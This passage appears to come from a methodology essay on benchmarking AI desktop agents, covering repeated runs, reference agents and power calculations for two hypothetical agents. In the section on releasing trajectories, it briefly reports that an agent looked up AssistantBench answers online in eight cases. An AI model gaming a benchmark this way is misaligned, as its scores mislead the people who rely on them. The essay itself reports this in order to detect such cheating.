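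8. *Fix the number of runs in advance, spread them over different days and publish them all.* Fixing the number prevents a laboratory from stopping when it happens to be ahead. Spreading the runs reduces the effect of one bad day. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points within a day and daily conditions add another 1 point. Four runs on one day would have a standard error of 1.25 points, but four runs on four days would have one of 0.9.

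9. *Release the result of every task in every run, together with the trajectories.* Task results let others compare two agents task by task and recalculate scores when a task turns out to be faulty. Trajectories can expose cheating as well as bugs. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online.

Releasing trajectories gives future agents more answers to find, because the trajectories include complete solutions. To limit this, a laboratory could publish the task results openly and share the full trajectories only with people who agree not to repost them or train on them. Checking would be slower but still possible.

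### Choosing the reference agent

The reference agent's score should be able to fall or rise when conditions change, such as when a server is slower or faster. A score between about 30% and 80% would leave room for both, whereas a score of 3% can hardly fall and one of 99% can hardly rise.

The reference agent should use the desktop the same way as the agents under test, with the same waits before screenshots and the same ability to run code. One reference agent may not be enough when the agents under test work very differently from each other.

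Extra runs of an open agent also cost little once a laboratory has the hardware, so the laboratory can measure the reference score more precisely than it could if the agent used an expensive closed planner.

### Heron and Egret at two laboratories

Suppose Heron's laboratory wants to know whether its agent is really worse than Egret, the other hypothetical agent, which belongs to a second laboratory. Both use the same 361 tasks, and both agents have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. The number of runs each laboratory needs to detect a true difference of δ points is

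n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from wanting to detect the difference four times out of five (80% power). For a 3-point difference, n is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 9, or 3.9, so each laboratory needs four runs.

This assumes that the laboratories already know the standard deviation from earlier tests. If they have to estimate it from the same eight runs, a standard t-test would detect the difference only about 65% of the time. They would need six runs each to reach 80%.

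After four runs each, Heron averages 61.5% and Egret 64.5%. The standard error of the 3-point gap is 1.5 × √(2/4), or 1.06 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points, so Egret appears to be better.

But the two laboratories have different servers. The gap they measured is the sum of two differences:

measured gap = (Egret's ability − Heron's ability) + (effect of Egret's setup − effect of Heron's setup) + chance

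More runs reduce only the last term. With 100 runs each, the interval would shrink to between 2.6 and 3.4 points, and the laboratories would know the sum of the first two terms very precisely, but not whether the 3 points came from a better agent or a faster server. More runs can even mislead, because the narrower interval makes the wrong explanation look more certain.

Suppose each laboratory also runs the same reference agent four times. It averages 55.0% on Heron's setup and 57.5% on Egret's. Since the agent is the same, the 2.5-point difference must come from the setups or from chance. Subtracting it from Egret's lead leaves 0.5 points.

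The corrected figure is less precise because it includes the chance variation of four averages instead of two. Its standard error is 1.5 points, and its interval runs from −2.4 to 3.4. Because that interval includes zero, the laboratories can no longer say which agent is better. Running the reference agent ten times at each laboratory would narrow the interval slightly, to between −2.0 and 3.0.

The correction also assumes that the setup affects all three agents equally. If Egret runs programs that need a lot of memory and gains 4 points from the larger server, while the reference agent gains 2.5, the corrected lead still includes 1.5 points that come from the server. Using two reference agents, one that only clicks and one that also runs code, would help detect this problem. A single correction would be reasonable if their scores differed between the laboratories by 2.4 and 2.6 points, but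 not if they differed by 0 and 5.

A reference agent with its own local models also cannot reveal a problem with a closed planner's service. If Heron's laboratory has a lower rate limit and loses tasks to timeouts, the reference agent will score just as well as before. Laboratories have to look for these problems in the records of planner delays and errors.

If the laboratories are willing to exchange agents, it is better for each to run both Heron and Egret on its own setup and subtract one score from the other. Any effect that a setup has on both agents then cancels out. The table shows the total runs needed, across both laboratories and all agents, to detect a true difference between Heron and Egret with 80% power. It assumes that every agent has the same known standard deviation of 1.5 points and that each laboratory runs each of its agents equally often.

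| Design | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | Removes a shared setup effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each laboratory runs its own agent | 18 runs | 8 runs | 4 runs | No |
| Each also runs the reference agent | 72 runs | 32 runs | 12 runs | Yes |
| Each runs both Heron and Egret | 20 runs | 8 runs | 4 runs | Yes |

For a 3-point difference, two runs of each agent at each laboratory are as informative as four runs of one agent at each, and they remove the shared effect of the setup without requiring more runs. The exchange also tests the assumption behind the correction. If Egret leads by 3 points at both laboratories, the lead is probably due to the agent. If it leads by 6 at one and 0 at the other, the lead probably depends on the machine. With eight runs in total, the 6-point difference between the two leads has a standard error of 2.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

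An exchange requires both laboratories to share their harnesses and have access to both planners. The reference agent needs four times as many runs to detect a 3-point difference, but it works even when a company won't share its agent. Its runs can also be reused, so if ten laboratories publish scores for the same reference agent on the same tasks, each can compare its setup with the other nine without arranging any exchanges.
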